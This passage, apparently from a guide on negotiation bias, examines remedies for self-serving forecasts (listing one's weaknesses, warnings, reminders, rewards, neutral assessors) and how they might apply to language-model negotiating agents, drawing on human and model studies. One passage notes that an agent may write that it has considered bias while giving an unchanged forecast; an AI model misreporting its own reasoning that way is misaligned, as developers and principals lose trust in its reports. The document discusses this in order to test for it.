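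According to the Scientific American article, one simple version of the exercise, writing an essay about the other side's point of view, did not seem to reduce the bias. This may be because people think of rebuttals to their opponent's arguments while describing them.

Long practice at questioning both sides' cases might do more than writing a single essay. Frenkel and Stark discuss a study of California trials that counted a decision as an error when a party rejected an offer and then did no better at trial. In personal injury cases, plaintiffs made such errors 53.2 percent of the time overall, but 45.2 percent in cases with a lawyer who also worked as a mediator. The figures for defendants were 26.3 and 16.8 percent. Mediators regularly have to understand both parties and question both cases. But lawyers who choose to become mediators may have been more balanced from the start, and their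 clients may differ too, so mediation practice may not have caused the lower error rates.

### Writing the prompt for an agent

The following prompt for the plaintiff's agent in the accident case adapts the version used with people. Its details are inferred from the studies above, because there is no direct test on agents to draw on.

> You represent the plaintiff. Before estimating the award, list the three to five facts in the file that would most help a judge rule against your client. For each fact, give the page number and explain how much it should affect the award and why. Do not rebut these facts. Then estimate what a neutral judge would award, and give a range.

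The agent is asked for page numbers because a model can easily produce weaknesses that would fit any lawsuit, such as "a judge may see the case differently". One of Stark and Milyavsky's law students noted that the plaintiff went months without seeing a doctor. This specific fact clearly bears on damages, and someone reading the agent's list can check it against the file.

The limit is three to five weaknesses because asking people for ten alternatives backfired. A model may not find listing ten as hard as people do, but it may invent weaknesses to reach that number. The agent is told not to rebut the weaknesses so that it doesn't turn the exercise into another argument for its client. It can weigh the rebuttals when it makes the estimate.

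The prompt omits the 1997 warning paragraph so that a developer can tell whether listing weaknesses works without it. It also asks for a forecast rather than a fair settlement, because the evidence from people gives little reason to expect the list to change judgments of fairness. This remedy may be the wrong one if the agents are arguing about a fair share and no judge will rule.

The list should come after the agent has read the file and before it makes a forecast, sets a limit or sends an offer. Once the agent has opened at $90,000, a more realistic forecast may come too late to change the talks. New evidence calls for a new list, preferably written by a fresh instance.

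Listing weaknesses needs more care when an agent already has a forecast from an instance that was given no role. That instance had no side to favour, so asking the plaintiff's agent to lower the forecast after considering only the plaintiff's weaknesses would bias it against the plaintiff. The developer can use the list to check whether that instance missed anything, but should then ask for the strengths of the case as well. Listing only weaknesses carries the same risk for models that already concede too readily.

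### Keeping the list private

In the 1997 experiment, neither the opponent nor the judge saw the list. Babcock and colleagues considered this an important advantage because nobody could use the list to manipulate the other side. If the lists had been public, each student would have had good reason to write down trivial weaknesses and hide serious ones.

An agent can reveal its list of weaknesses by accident. If it writes the list and negotiates in the same session, the list stays in its context, the text the model can draw on when writing its next message. An agent trying to sound reasonable might tell the defendant that its client's medical records are sparse. Telling the agent to keep the list secret helps only if it follows the instruction every time, even when the other agent asks directly about weaknesses.

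A safer arrangement is for one instance to write the list and the forecast, and for software to pass only the forecast to the negotiating instance. The negotiator then doesn't see the reasons, so if part of the benefit in 1997 came from negotiators holding their views less firmly, the forecast alone might not reproduce it. A developer could compare this arrangement with the shared-session version, and search the messages from the shared-session version for anything on the list.

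Because the exercise is private, the other side also cannot verify it, and must trust a company's promise that its agent considered the weaknesses of its case. Babcock and colleagues suggested that courts could add the exercise to pretrial conferences or mediation. Similarly, a platform that hosts negotiations between agents could run the exercise for both sides and keep both lists sealed.

### Knowing something without using it

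An agent may list the weaknesses of its case well and then ignore the list when it bargains. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found a similar gap between what agents knew about the other side and how they used it. Their agents negotiated the sale of a car over ten terms, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty. In some conditions, the buyer, the seller or both received a ranked summary of what the other side cared about. The agents ran on Qwen3-235B-A22B, and the researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1. Both models now have successors.

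When the agents had the summary, their written reasoning identified the other side's main priorities with more than 70 percent accuracy by the middle of the talks. But they rarely used this knowledge to trade something they cared little about for something they wanted. Offers that moved towards the other side's preferences usually gained the agents nothing on their own priorities. In the sedan negotiations, the final price depended strongly on the first price proposed, and only weakly on how much either party cared about price.

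Cosentino and colleagues then required each agent to write down, before every offer, what it would give and what it would ask for in return. These plans made individual offers look more strategic but did not make the final deals more efficient. Among agents that knew each other's preferences, failures to agree rose from 13 to 20 percent. With 100 negotiations in each group, that difference could be due to chance.

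This experiment concerned the other side's preferences, so it does not show that listing the weaknesses of one's own case would fail. An agent can benefit from such a list just by forecasting more accurately, which is easier than planning an exchange over many turns. But the experiment does show why a good list is poor evidence that the remedy works. A developer needs to check separately whether the forecast changed, whether the agent's limit changed with it, and whether the agent accepted offers it would otherwise have refused.

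There is more encouraging evidence that models can carry out human debiasing exercises as written procedures. In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) turned each of five methods that psychologists use to reduce prejudice into three steps. In perspective-taking, the model adopts the viewpoint of the person being stereotyped, imagines their experience and takes it into account in its answer. In another method, the model recognises a stereotype, considers why it may be wrong and replaces it.

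The researchers tried showing models worked examples, training them on such examples, and having them revise their own first answers by following the steps. Across five tests of social bias, revision alone and revision combined with training worked best on all three models. Training alone helped much less. The five psychological methods produced similar results, which suggests that the revision procedure mattered more than which method was used.

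This suggests that a negotiating agent could instead make a forecast first, then list the facts that suggest the forecast is too favourable to its client, and then revise it. The developer could then compare the two forecasts to measure how much the list changed the agent's estimate. The agent might defend its first number, though, so it is worth trying the list both before and after the first forecast.

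Success with stereotypes may not carry over to self-serving forecasts. A model can often recognise a stereotype from the wording of a single sentence, but bias in a forecast of $45,000 shows only when someone compares it with the evidence or the other side's forecast. The stereotype tests also did not give the model a client who would benefit from the biased answer. Raj and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.5-27B, all much smaller than the leading models, and none of their tests involved bargaining.

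### When only one side makes a list

Both members of each pair in the 1997 experiment received the same treatment, so the results do not show what happens when only one negotiator lists its weaknesses. That will often be the situation when a company sets up its own agent.

Suppose listing weaknesses lowers the plaintiff's forecast from $42,000 to $33,000 and raises the defendant's from $20,000 to $28,000. Each side can still avoid $15,000 in fees by settling at the third bid, or $10,000 by settling at the fourth. Suppose also that any deal falls in the middle of the settlement zone.

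| Who lists weaknesses | Zone at the third bid | Zone at the fourth bid | Middle of the zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | $27,000 to $35,000 | none | $31,000 at the third bid |
| Plaintiff only | $18,000 to $35,000 | $23,000 to $30,000 | $26,500 |
| Defendant only | $27,000 to $43,000 | $32,000 to $38,000 | $35,000 |
| Both sides | $18,000 to $43,000 | $23,000 to $38,000 | $30,500 |

At the third bid, a deal was possible without any list, so if only the plaintiff lists the weaknesses of her case, she receives $4,500 less. At the fourth bid, no deal was possible without a list. If $33,000 is the better forecast of the judge's award, she could expect to keep $23,000 after going to the judge, so settling at $26,500 leaves her $3,500 better off. Making a list when the other side does not is therefore worthwhile only if the talks would otherwise fail.

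Each side does best here if only the other side makes a list. The plaintiff would rather settle at $35,000 than at $30,500, and the defendant would rather pay $26,500. Babcock and colleagues were right that a negotiator can't use a private list to mislead the opponent, but a negotiator may still gain by skipping the list and staying stubborn. If both sides do so, they are back in the first row, with no possible deal by the fourth bid.

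The loss comes from assuming that a lower forecast leads to lower demands, but a negotiator can lower their minimum without lowering their opening offer. People may find it hard to argue confidently for a sum they no longer believe in, but a developer can have software set an AI agent's minimum and give the negotiating instance a separate plan for its offers.

The experiment by Cosentino and colleagues is the closest evidence on what happens when only one agent receives extra help, and it gives some reason for caution. When only the seller knew the buyer's priorities, the seller's average score fell from 0.446 to 0.402 and the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719. On this scale, 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is ideal. The seller seems to have used its knowledge to please the buyer. Failures to agree also rose, from 13 to 22 percent.

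The buyer's gain is clear, but the seller's loss and the extra failures could be due to chance. In the other half of the study, agents with no information and no trade plan failed to agree in 5 percent of negotiations, compared with 13 percent under what appears to be the same set-up, so the failure rate varied considerably between runs. An agent that has listed its own weaknesses might be accommodating in the same way. To test this, a developer can give the list to only one side, run the same cases with the sides swapped, and compare what each principal receives and how many pairs settle.

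## Warnings, rewards for accuracy and other appeals to motive

In most experiments, people have failed to correct their bias when they were told that they were probably biased, asked to be neutral, or paid for a good forecast. All three methods leave negotiators to find and correct the bias themselves. They are easier than having negotiators list the weaknesses of a case, and with a language-model agent each takes only a sentence in the prompt.

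### Telling negotiators about the bias

Before they tried the list of weaknesses, Babcock and her colleagues told disputants about self-serving bias. Babcock and Loewenstein reported in their 1997 review that the warning changed neither the size of the bias nor how often pairs settled.

According to Babcock and colleagues, learning about the self-serving bias led disputants to expect it in their opponents, but they seemed to think that they were immune themselves. Psychologists call this the bias blind spot, the tendency to recognise a bias in other people but not in oneself.

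People may have this blind spot because they look for bias by checking their own reasons. Suppose the plaintiff in the accident case has dismissed a witness who was unsure of the motorcycle's speed. When she reviews her reasoning, she finds a sensible objection and no sign of favouritism. She can't see that she would have taken the same witness more seriously if she had been the defendant. She can spot her opponent's bias more easily because his conclusion looks wrong to her from the start.

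A warning could even make settlement less likely, because a plaintiff who thinks only the defendant is biased has a new reason to discount the defendant's arguments and wait for him to give in. The experiment found no fall in settlements, so this is only a possibility.

*Creating Convergence* gives no sample size or effect size for the warning experiment, so it is unclear how large an improvement the researchers could have missed. The result agrees with earlier work. Baruch Fischhoff told people about hindsight bias, which makes past events seem more predictable than they were, and advised them to work harder, but this did not reduce the bias. Jeklic's study of legal advisers is more encouraging, because a warning was among the interventions that reduced self-serving bias, though none removed it.

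People don't seem to learn about their bias from experience either. Babcock and colleagues point out that to notice the bias, a litigant would have to go to trial many times and keep doing worse than expected, and even then might blame unfair judges. They cite evidence that trial lawyers and experienced negotiators of teachers' contracts have the bias too.

### Reminding advocates to be neutral

A reminder is easier to accept than a warning because nobody has to admit to being biased. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) tested a reminder on law students who had just argued a case.

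Over six semesters, 391 students at two American law schools took part in a mock Supreme Court argument about insider trading. In each group of three, one student represented the government, which was appealing, another represented the defendant, and the third played a justice. In five of the semesters, students learned their role in class, spent 15 to 30 minutes reading roughly 1,200 words, and argued for ten minutes. They then predicted who would win.

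Half of the government's advocates predicted that the government would win, compared with a fifth of the defendant's advocates, a gap of 30 percentage points (95 percent interval, 19 to 41). Forty percent of the justices predicted a government win. In the remaining semester, students had their roles for five days before the argument, and the gap was almost the same.

In the last two semesters, a random half of the students read a reminder before making their prediction that their role had been "that of an advocate", along with a request for their opinion as neutral observers. The gap was 26 points among advocates who saw the reminder and 31 among all the other advocates who had learned their role in class.

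Spamann concludes that the reminder did not meaningfully reduce the bias, but the evidence for this is weak. Only 51 advocates saw the reminder, and the margins of error are wide enough that it could have removed the whole gap or widened it by more than 20 points. Spamann acknowledges that a sizeable benefit is possible. The study is much better evidence that the bias appears quickly than that reminders don't work.

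The reminder did seem to make students more likely to predict a government win. In those two semesters, 42 percent of students who saw it predicted one, compared with 24 percent of those who didn't. Spamann suggests that it pushed students towards even odds, although they reported no less confidence. Because the shift occurred among advocates on both sides, it did little to narrow the gap between them. If a reminder raised both forecasts in the accident case by $5,000, the settlement zone would move up by $5,000 but be no wider.

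Spamann contrasts the reminder with two exercises that did eliminate role-induced bias in other studies. In one, people listed the weaknesses of their own case. In the other, from a 2018 study by Mark Schweizer, they estimated each probability needed for a Bayesian calculation, which updates a belief as evidence comes in, and then saw the result. Both exercises changed how people reached an answer, whereas the reminder changed only what they were supposed to aim for.

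### Paying for an accurate forecast

In the accident case, the reward for a good forecast was small compared with the money at stake in the bargaining. A bigger reward might have made people more careful. Engel and Glöckner tested this by paying participants only for accuracy.

Their participants, students in Bonn, played interns for either the prosecution or the defence in the trial of Hans, an employee accused of stealing €5,200 from his company's safe. The evidence against him included a technician who was 95 percent sure of having seen him leave the office in a hurry, and the evidence in his favour included a manager who met him at a school across town shortly afterwards. The interns read all the evidence and spent 20 minutes sketching a speech for their side. After their role ended, they predicted how real judges had decided the case. The researchers had put the same evidence to four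 judges in Oldenburg, three of whom would have convicted.

| Reason to be accurate | Participants | Prosecution interns who predicted conviction | Defence interns who predicted conviction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €5 for a correct answer | 149 | 64% | 50% | 14 points |
| €100 for a correct answer, paid in one case in ten | 92 | 56% | 40% | 16 points |
| A good forecast helps one's own side in plea talks | 29 | 46% | 37% | 9 points |

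The €100 reward showed no sign of reducing the bias, although the second experiment was too small to rule out that it reduced it somewhat. On its own, the 16-point gap falls just short of statistical significance. Leaving out seven people whose prediction differed from their own verdict makes it significant, but that is a weak reason to trust it. Pooling the first two experiments gives a gap of about 15 points, with a rough 95 percent interval of 2 to 27, which is good evidence of a bias among people paid to be accurate.

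The money did make people try harder. They spent about 40 seconds on the prediction when €100 was at stake and about 24 seconds when €5 was. In both experiments, the slower half of participants had no detectable bias, so thinking for longer may have reduced bias. Alternatively, people who were less biased to begin with may have taken longer because they found the case harder to predict. Engel and Glöckner could not tell which explanation was right because they measured how long people took but did not control it.

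The researchers also looked for the mechanism behind the bias. Before hearing about the case, participants rated similar pieces of evidence in everyday stories, such as a bystander who was 95 percent sure of having seen someone bring flowers for a colleague. After making their prediction, they rated the evidence again, on a scale from −500 to 500. In the first experiment, the interns mostly played down evidence against their own side. Prosecution interns lowered their ratings of the evidence in Hans's favour by an average of 125 points, and defence interns lowered their ratings of the evidence against him by 55. Neither group raised its ratings of its own side's evidence by much.

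Once the analysis controlled for these changes, the interns' role no longer affected their prediction. How often they looked up each side's evidence did not explain the bias, and Engel and Glöckner conclude that coherence shifts cause it. The case for this is good but incomplete, because the interns gave the second set of ratings after making their prediction and may have adjusted the ratings to match.

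The timing also limits what the experiments show about motive. The interns had no reason to favour a side when they made the prediction, but they may well have wanted their side to win while they were writing its speech. A related study that Engel and Glöckner describe found that assigning people a side was enough to make them wish it would win. That wish could have started the bias, and coherence could have kept it in place after the wish was gone. Either way, a reward offered after someone has interpreted the evidence comes late, and none of the experiments offered one before the first reading.

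In the third experiment, the researchers appealed to loyalty instead of money, telling the interns that an accurate forecast would help their own side negotiate a plea bargain. Each prosecution intern wrote down the smallest fine they would accept, and each defence intern the largest they would offer, from 0 to 100 days' income. If the defence's figure was at least as high as the prosecution's, the midpoint became the fine. Otherwise the court would decide, and a conviction would cost Hans 100 days' income.

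On average, the prosecution demanded 70 days and the defence offered 18. Half of the defence interns offered nothing. Engel and Glöckner treat the difference as bias, because exaggerating makes a deal less likely. But under a midpoint rule, a side can also gain by exaggerating a little, since its number shifts the midpoint. Some of the gap may therefore be ordinary bargaining, and the experiment, with 29 participants, was too small to estimate either effect precisely.

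### What each appeal needs from the negotiator

A warning about self-serving bias helps only if the listener can detect the bias in their own judgment. A language model can probably describe how the bias affects negotiators in general, since researchers have written about it for decades. But correcting its own forecast would require an estimate of how much its role in the negotiation had skewed that forecast. Asking the model to explain its forecast won't reliably provide this estimate, because the explanation may not match the computation that produced the forecast.

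A developer can measure how much an agent's forecasts shift with the side it represents by running the same case files with the sides swapped. Suppose the forecasts average $12,000 higher when the agent represents the plaintiff. If the bias is equal on both sides, software could subtract $6,000 from every forecast the agent makes for a plaintiff and add $6,000 to every forecast it makes for a defendant. This correction would not require the agent to recognize its own bias, but it is untested, and because it is based on an average, it would be wrong for many individual cases.

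A reward for accuracy can work only if the recipient wants it and can earn it by trying harder. A model can't spend €100, so offering it money only adds words to the prompt, though those words might lead to a longer or more careful answer, as an instruction to be accurate might. Rewarding a model during training when its forecasts match real rulings is closer to paying a person, but this works by changing the model, so a company that only uses the model can't do it with a prompt.

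Some evidence suggests that human findings about motive don't carry over to language models. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four studies of political reasoning on what they call base language models. People in such studies may be trying to reach accurate beliefs or defend beliefs they like. The models did not behave as people would be expected to.

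Other appeals rely on a dislike of loss. A mediator might remind the plaintiff that every refusal costs her another $5,000 in fees. An AI agent doesn't pay the fees and needn't fear them, but it can include them in its calculations if its instructions say that its principal pays. The reminder then gives the agent a reason to settle but doesn't correct its forecast, so an agent that expects a $60,000 award will still turn down $40,000, even though refusing adds $5,000 in fees.

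A lawyer who will face the same opponent next month may want to protect a reputation for being reasonable. An AI agent that starts each session with no memory has no reputation of its own to protect, although its principal does. A prompt about future dealings can still affect what the agent does, as the drop in broken contracts in the catering study showed. But an agent can't produce an unbiased forecast just by deciding to, the way it can keep a contract. Concern for appearances might make its messages politer and its offers more moderate without changing its forecast.

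### When a model takes the warning as an order

People decide how to interpret a warning about self-serving bias, whereas a language model receives it as part of its instructions. The model may correct its forecast, ignore the warning, or overcorrect by conceding too much.

Suppose the best available forecast in the accident case is $33,000, but the plaintiff's agent expects $45,000 because of its role and the defendant's agent expects $30,000. Settling now would still avoid one period of fees. The table shows what could happen after the plaintiff's agent reads a warning, assuming any deal falls in the middle of the settlement zone.

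| The agent's response | Its new forecast | Settlement zone | Deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the warning | $45,000 | none | none |
| Corrects the bias | $33,000 | $28,000 to $35,000 | $31,500 |
| Overcorrects | $22,000 | $17,000 to $35,000 | $26,000 |

The agent that overcorrects has the widest zone and is the most likely to settle. But its principal could expect to keep $28,000 by going to the judge, so the deal at $26,000 leaves her $2,000 worse off. Someone who looked only at settlement rates would think this warning worked best.

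A warning that includes a number could make overcorrection more likely. If both agents read that plaintiffs' forecasts are typically $20,000 higher than defendants', neither can tell from that figure how much of the difference comes from its own side. If both corrected for all of it, the plaintiff's forecast would fall by $20,000 and the defendant's would rise by $20,000. An expectation gap of $21,783 would become −$18,217, with the defendant expecting a larger award than the plaintiff.

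An agent may also write that it has considered the risk of bias and then give the same forecast as before, so a developer should compare its forecasts with and without the warning.

### Debiasing prompts on language models

The studies below that tested these prompts on language models had the models judge news and scientific evidence, answer questions about social groups, bid in auctions or rank schools. None involved bargaining, so the results apply to negotiating agents only by analogy.

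The closest analogy to role-induced bias comes from Dash, Reymond and colleagues (2026), in *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*. They gave eight models eight personas, covering four political and social attributes, and tested them on two tasks from studies with people. On the first, telling true headlines from misinformation, models did up to 9 percent worse with a persona than without one. On the second, evaluating numerical evidence from scientific studies, models with a political persona were up to 90 percent more likely to evaluate evidence on gun control correctly if the right answer suited that persona's politics.

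These are the largest effects that Dash and colleagues found, and typical ones may be much smaller. They also tried conventional debiasing prompts, which were largely ineffective, so adding a sentence about fairness to an agent's instructions may not help much if its role stays the same.

The results are consistent with those of Pate and colleagues if the bias comes from the persona. A model may imitate a partisan's mistaken reasoning only when it has to play a partisan. If the same is true of a model that plays the plaintiff's lawyer, keeping the role out of the forecasting stage should work better than telling the model to be objective. But the bias from the lawyer's role could be weaker or easier to correct, because being on the plaintiff's side doesn't come with a ready-made opinion about a particular motorcycle accident, the way a political identity does about gun control.

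Another approach is to prompt the agent to take on a fairer character, such as an honest and modest person. In *The Illusion of Debiasing*, Feng, Fang and Evans (2026) tested whether such personality prompts reduce social bias in GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-V3.2. They raised or lowered one of six personality traits at a time.

All three models followed the instructions when they described themselves, but their biases mostly remained. In one test, they answered questions about social groups that didn't include enough information, so the right answer was always "unknown". No persona reliably reduced the models' reliance on stereotypes, and some increased it. In another test, the models continued sentences about different groups, and the researchers measured how positive the text was. The personas often made the text more positive for every group, but the differences between groups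 rarely changed by more than chance would explain.

The personas usually produced no reliable change in the differences between groups. However, some reduced GPT-4o-mini's differences between racial groups, and others increased its differences between religious groups. The study's title emphasises this less common result, a redistribution of bias.

As with Spamann's reminder, the prompt moved answers in the same direction for all the groups compared and left the gaps between groups roughly unchanged. An agent with a fair-minded persona might likewise write kinder messages to its opponent without changing what it expects from the judge. Feng and colleagues tested only short descriptions of personality and note that longer descriptions, worked examples or further training might do more.

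### Telling the agent what follows from each choice

Some prompts do improve decisions. In *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), Zhu, Shah and Parkes studied auctions and school admissions in which an agent does best by being truthful, whatever the others do. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, choosing these old models because they still make plenty of mistakes.

In the auctions, three bidders each had a private value of up to $49 for an item, and the winner paid the second-highest bid. Under this rule, bidders do best by bidding their full value. The models tended to bid less. Many planned to bid just below their value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only when winners pay their own bid.

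One prompt explained that the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, that any other bidder pays nothing, and that the bid determines only which of these happens. Economists call working through such cases contingent reasoning. This prompt reduced the average error from $3.20 to $1.29. A shorter prompt, which stated that the bid determines whether the agent wins and not what it pays, reduced it to $1.95. Both improvements are statistically significant when tested individually, but fall slightly short of significance after a correction for all twenty prompts in the comparison.

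The same approach worked in school admissions. Each model played a student who ranked four schools, and a student rejected by one school moved to the next on the list. Ranking the schools honestly is the best strategy, yet the models put 4.2 percent of pairs of schools in the wrong order. Describing what happens after each acceptance or rejection reduced this to 1.7 percent. Telling the models that a rejection only sends them to their next choice reduced it to 0.2 percent.

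Prompts that appealed to attitudes did not help. Those based on prospect theory, which holds that people give more weight to losses than to equal gains, did not reliably improve the bids. An endowment framing, which normally means presenting an item as something the bidder already has, seemed to make bids worse, but the effect was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Telling the models to be risk-averse clearly backfired, raising the average error from $3.20 to $4.71.

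Prompting the models to reason more did not improve their bids much either. Asking them to think about what their opponents would do made the bids worse. When Zhu and colleagues told them to consider the worst case for each bid, the share of written plans that mentioned a worst case rose from 2 to 43 percent, but the bids hardly changed. Conversely, none of the 600 plans written after the short, successful prompt repeated the fact in that prompt. The plans were therefore a poor guide to whether a prompt had worked.

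A negotiating agent's equivalent of the successful prompts would be a plain statement of what follows from accepting or refusing. When one period of fees remains, the plaintiff's agent could be told: "If you accept $30,000, your client keeps $30,000. If you refuse and the talks fail, your client receives the judge's award minus a further $5,000 in fees." That could help an agent that turns down good offers because it has overlooked the fees or is trying to look tough.

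It would not help an agent whose forecast is wrong. An agent that expects an award of $45,000 would compare $30,000 with $40,000 and refuse, which is correct given what it believes. This problem did not arise in the auctions, because each bidder knew exactly what the item was worth to it. Bargaining also has no single strategy that is best whatever the other side does, and Zhu and colleagues note that thinking about opponents may be useful in such tasks.

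## Getting an assessment from a neutral third party

Warnings, rewards and listing weaknesses all leave negotiators to correct their own judgment. A neutral assessor is a third party with no stake in the dispute who estimates the likely or fair outcome, without necessarily deciding it. Both sides receive this estimate, unlike a role-free estimate that one side's own agent makes in private.

A housing dispute in China shows how this can work. In 2009, Sun agreed to transfer the right to use a public housing unit to Gong for 6,700 yuan per square metre. Gong paid and moved in, but the official transfer was still unfinished in 2023, when the local government stopped all transfers of this kind. Sun sued to get the home back, and they had to agree on a refund. Mediators inspected the home, looked at the prices of similar private properties and proposed a reference price of 20,000 yuan per square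 metre. Both sides accepted the resulting terms. China's Supreme People's Court published the case in a database. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) later used that database to simulate mediation between language models.

### Four kinds of help

| Form | What the third party does | How it could prevent an impasse |
|---|---|---|
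| Non-binding estimate | Forecasts the award or names a fair figure | Narrows the expectation gap |
| Mediation | Talks with both sides, often separately, and chooses what to pass on | Corrects forecasts, calms the talks and finds trades |
| Conciliation | Suggests settlements that either side can refuse | Puts forward a proposal that neither side wrote |
| Binding arbitration | Decides the dispute | Replaces agreement with a decision |

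The names overlap in practice, and many mediators also suggest terms. Unlike the mediator in CoopEval, none of these third parties plays on the parties' behalf.

A proposal from a neutral third party can help even if it contains no new information. People tend to value an offer less because their opponent made it, which psychologists call reactive devaluation. A plaintiff may suspect that $33,000 is too low because the defendant is willing to pay it, yet accept the same figure when someone with no stake in the case proposes it.

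Arbitration ends a dispute without an agreement, so it saves money only if it comes early or costs little. In the accident case, pairs that failed to settle and received the judge's award had already spent $50,000 on fees.

### How far each side has to move

Suppose that a neutral estimates the award at N, and each side moves a share w of the way from its own forecast towards N. The expectation gap shrinks from P − D to (1 − w)(P − D). A settlement zone therefore exists when

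w ≥ 1 − [c(P) + c(D)] / (P − D).

Suppose that in the accident case the plaintiff expects $55,000, the defendant expects $15,000, and the neutral third party estimates $31,000. The table shows the smallest move that makes a deal possible at each bid. With exactly that move, the two sides can settle at only one figure.

| Bid | Joint saving from settling | Smallest move towards the estimate | Plaintiff's new forecast | Defendant's new forecast | Only possible deal |
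|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $40,000 | none | $55,000 | $15,000 | $35,000 |
| 3 | $30,000 | 25% | $49,000 | $19,000 | $34,000 |
| 4 | $20,000 | 50% | $43,000 | $23,000 | $33,000 |
| 5 | $10,000 | 75% | $37,000 | $27,000 | $32,000 |
| 6 | $0 | 100% | $31,000 | $31,000 | $31,000 |

An early estimate needs much less influence than a late one. At the third bid, both sides can remain largely unconvinced and still settle.

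The condition for a deal does not depend on the estimate N, so an inaccurate estimate makes a deal possible just as well as an accurate one. If the neutral had estimated $45,000, a 50 percent move at the fourth bid would still have allowed a deal, but at $40,000 instead of $33,000. A higher settlement rate is therefore not evidence that the neutral's estimate is accurate.

Both sides also have to listen to the neutral estimate. At the fourth bid, even if the defendant adopted it completely, the defendant's forecast would still be $24,000 below the plaintiff's unchanged forecast. Settling would save only $20,000, so there would be no room for a deal. The plaintiff could make a settlement possible alone, but only by moving $20,000 of the $24,000 between her forecast and the estimate.

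### Mediators and overconfident lawyers

In *Psychological Impediments to Mediation Success*, the law professor Korobkin describes a dispute he mediated in which the only question was whether the defendant had been negligent. The defendant's lawyer put his side's chance of winning at 90 percent and the plaintiff's lawyer put his at 70 percent, though the two figures should add up to 100 percent. If a win had been worth $100,000, the plaintiff's side would have expected to receive $70,000 and the defendant's side to pay $10,000. That $60,000 gap is larger than all the fees in the accident case combined.

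A mediator cannot take such figures at face value. Lawyers have reason to exaggerate their confidence, both to make the mediator press the other side harder and to reassure their own client. Korobkin thinks some of the confidence is real, though, because people in the accident experiments also made biased forecasts in private.

In another of his cases, each side focused on its strongest issue. The defendant was sure of winning at trial and gave little thought to the cost of getting there. The plaintiff was sure the judge would not dismiss the claim early and overlooked how hard it would be to prove. A neutral can correct this by estimating each stage separately. If the claim has an 80 percent chance of surviving the motion to dismiss and then a 30 percent chance at trial, the plaintiff's overall chance is 24 percent.

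Korobkin also suggests that when a lawyer can list the weaknesses of their case but has an answer to each one, the mediator ask the lawyer to assume that the client has lost and to explain the judge's likely reasoning. In laboratory studies, people judged an outcome more likely after explaining how it could happen. The technique would be easy to give to a negotiating agent, though the evidence for its use in mediation comes mainly from those studies and Korobkin's experience.

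### Disappointing results with people

The New Jersey automobile arbitration programme sent injury claims to arbitration before trial. Babcock and colleagues cite studies by Robert MacCoun, Allan Lind and Deborah Hensler which found that it had no appreciable effect on settlement rates or litigation costs. Most of the cases that went to arbitration would otherwise have settled, so the programme mostly replaced cheap settlements rather than trials.

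The prospect of arbitration can also give people a reason to hold out. In final-offer arbitration, each side submits a figure and the arbitrator must choose one of them. Korobkin describes experiments by Margaret Neale and Max Bazerman in which negotiators overestimated the chance that the arbitrator would choose their figure. Suppose the final offers are $50,000 and $20,000, and each side thinks it has a 65 percent chance. The plaintiff then expects $39,500, while the defendant expects to pay $30,500. In one experiment, students who learned about this overconfidence became less confident, a better result than most warnings achieve.

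Orley Ashenfelter and his colleagues compared several arbitration systems in a laboratory experiment published in 1992. Pairs failed to agree much more often when an arbitrator would step in than when failure cost them the whole sum, partly because arbitration reduces what they lose by not settling. Final-offer arbitration, which its supporters hoped would encourage concessions, led to at least as many disputes as ordinary arbitration. Using a language model as the arbitrator could reduce the parties' losses further, but it would also weaken their incentive to settle.

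Conciliation has a mixed record too. In one laboratory experiment, two people playing litigants bargained over how to divide a loss, and a random split applied if they failed to agree. In some sessions, a third person, the conciliator, could suggest settlements. About 29 percent of the 1,670 negotiations failed, and having a conciliator made no clear difference to the failure rate. In the experiment's two versions, which used different distributions for the random split, a conciliator raised the failure rate by an estimated 0.2 and 2.0 percentage points. Given the margins of error, a reduction of more than about 7 points is unlikely in either version.

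The conciliator did help pairs reach agreement sooner and with fewer offers. On average, the terms were no more equal than without a conciliator, but they were more equal when both litigants were selfish, as measured by a separate task in which they divided money. Conciliators' first suggestions tended to fall about halfway between an equal split and the split that would apply if the talks failed. Although conciliators had no stake in the outcome, their own attitudes to sharing affected whether pairs agreed and on what terms.

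This null result is more informative about suggestions than about forecasts. The litigants had no witness statements to interpret, so the conciliator had no misreading to correct. An estimate of a judge's award might be more helpful in a dispute like the accident case.

### A language model mediating for people

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) put 164 people in the role of an online seller. The buyer, played by GPT-4o, had ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believed the seller had sent the wrong one. The seller believed the buyer had misread the listing, and each had posted a bad review of the other. They bargained over a refund, the two reviews and apologies. Sellers could earn a bonus of up to $3 for a good deal but got no bonus if either side walked away.

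Some sellers had no mediator, some had an untrained person recruited online, and some had a language model. In the last group, GPT-5-mini read each message and decided whether to step in, and GPT-5 wrote the reply. Both kinds of mediator could see what each side cared about most.

| Mediator | Disputes | Ended in a walk-away |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 55 | 47.3% |
| None | 59 | 54.2% |
| Untrained person | 50 | 58.0% |

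The differences are not statistically significant (p = 0.53). Compared with no mediator, the model may have cut walk-aways by as much as 25 percentage points or raised them by as much as 11.

The model did seem to calm the sellers down. After its messages, the average score for anger, fear and sadness in their replies fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score did not fall significantly with human mediators. Another language model assigned these scores, which matched human ratings moderately well for anger but hardly at all for fear or sadness.

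The model suggested a trade-off at 38 percent of its opportunities, compared with 7 percent for the human mediators. The model's advantage over the human mediators in sellers' results grew as the two sides' priorities diverged, which is when trades are most useful. The two sides' combined results showed the same pattern, but it fell just short of statistical significance.

A seller who has calmed down can still be sure that the buyer misread the listing. The mediators were told to deal with hostility, deadlock and misunderstandings, and nobody estimated how an outsider would rule. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether a neutral estimate would narrow the gap between the two sides' expectations. Because every buyer was a model, it also doesn't show how well a model mediates between two people. Nor does it show how a model compares with a professional mediator.

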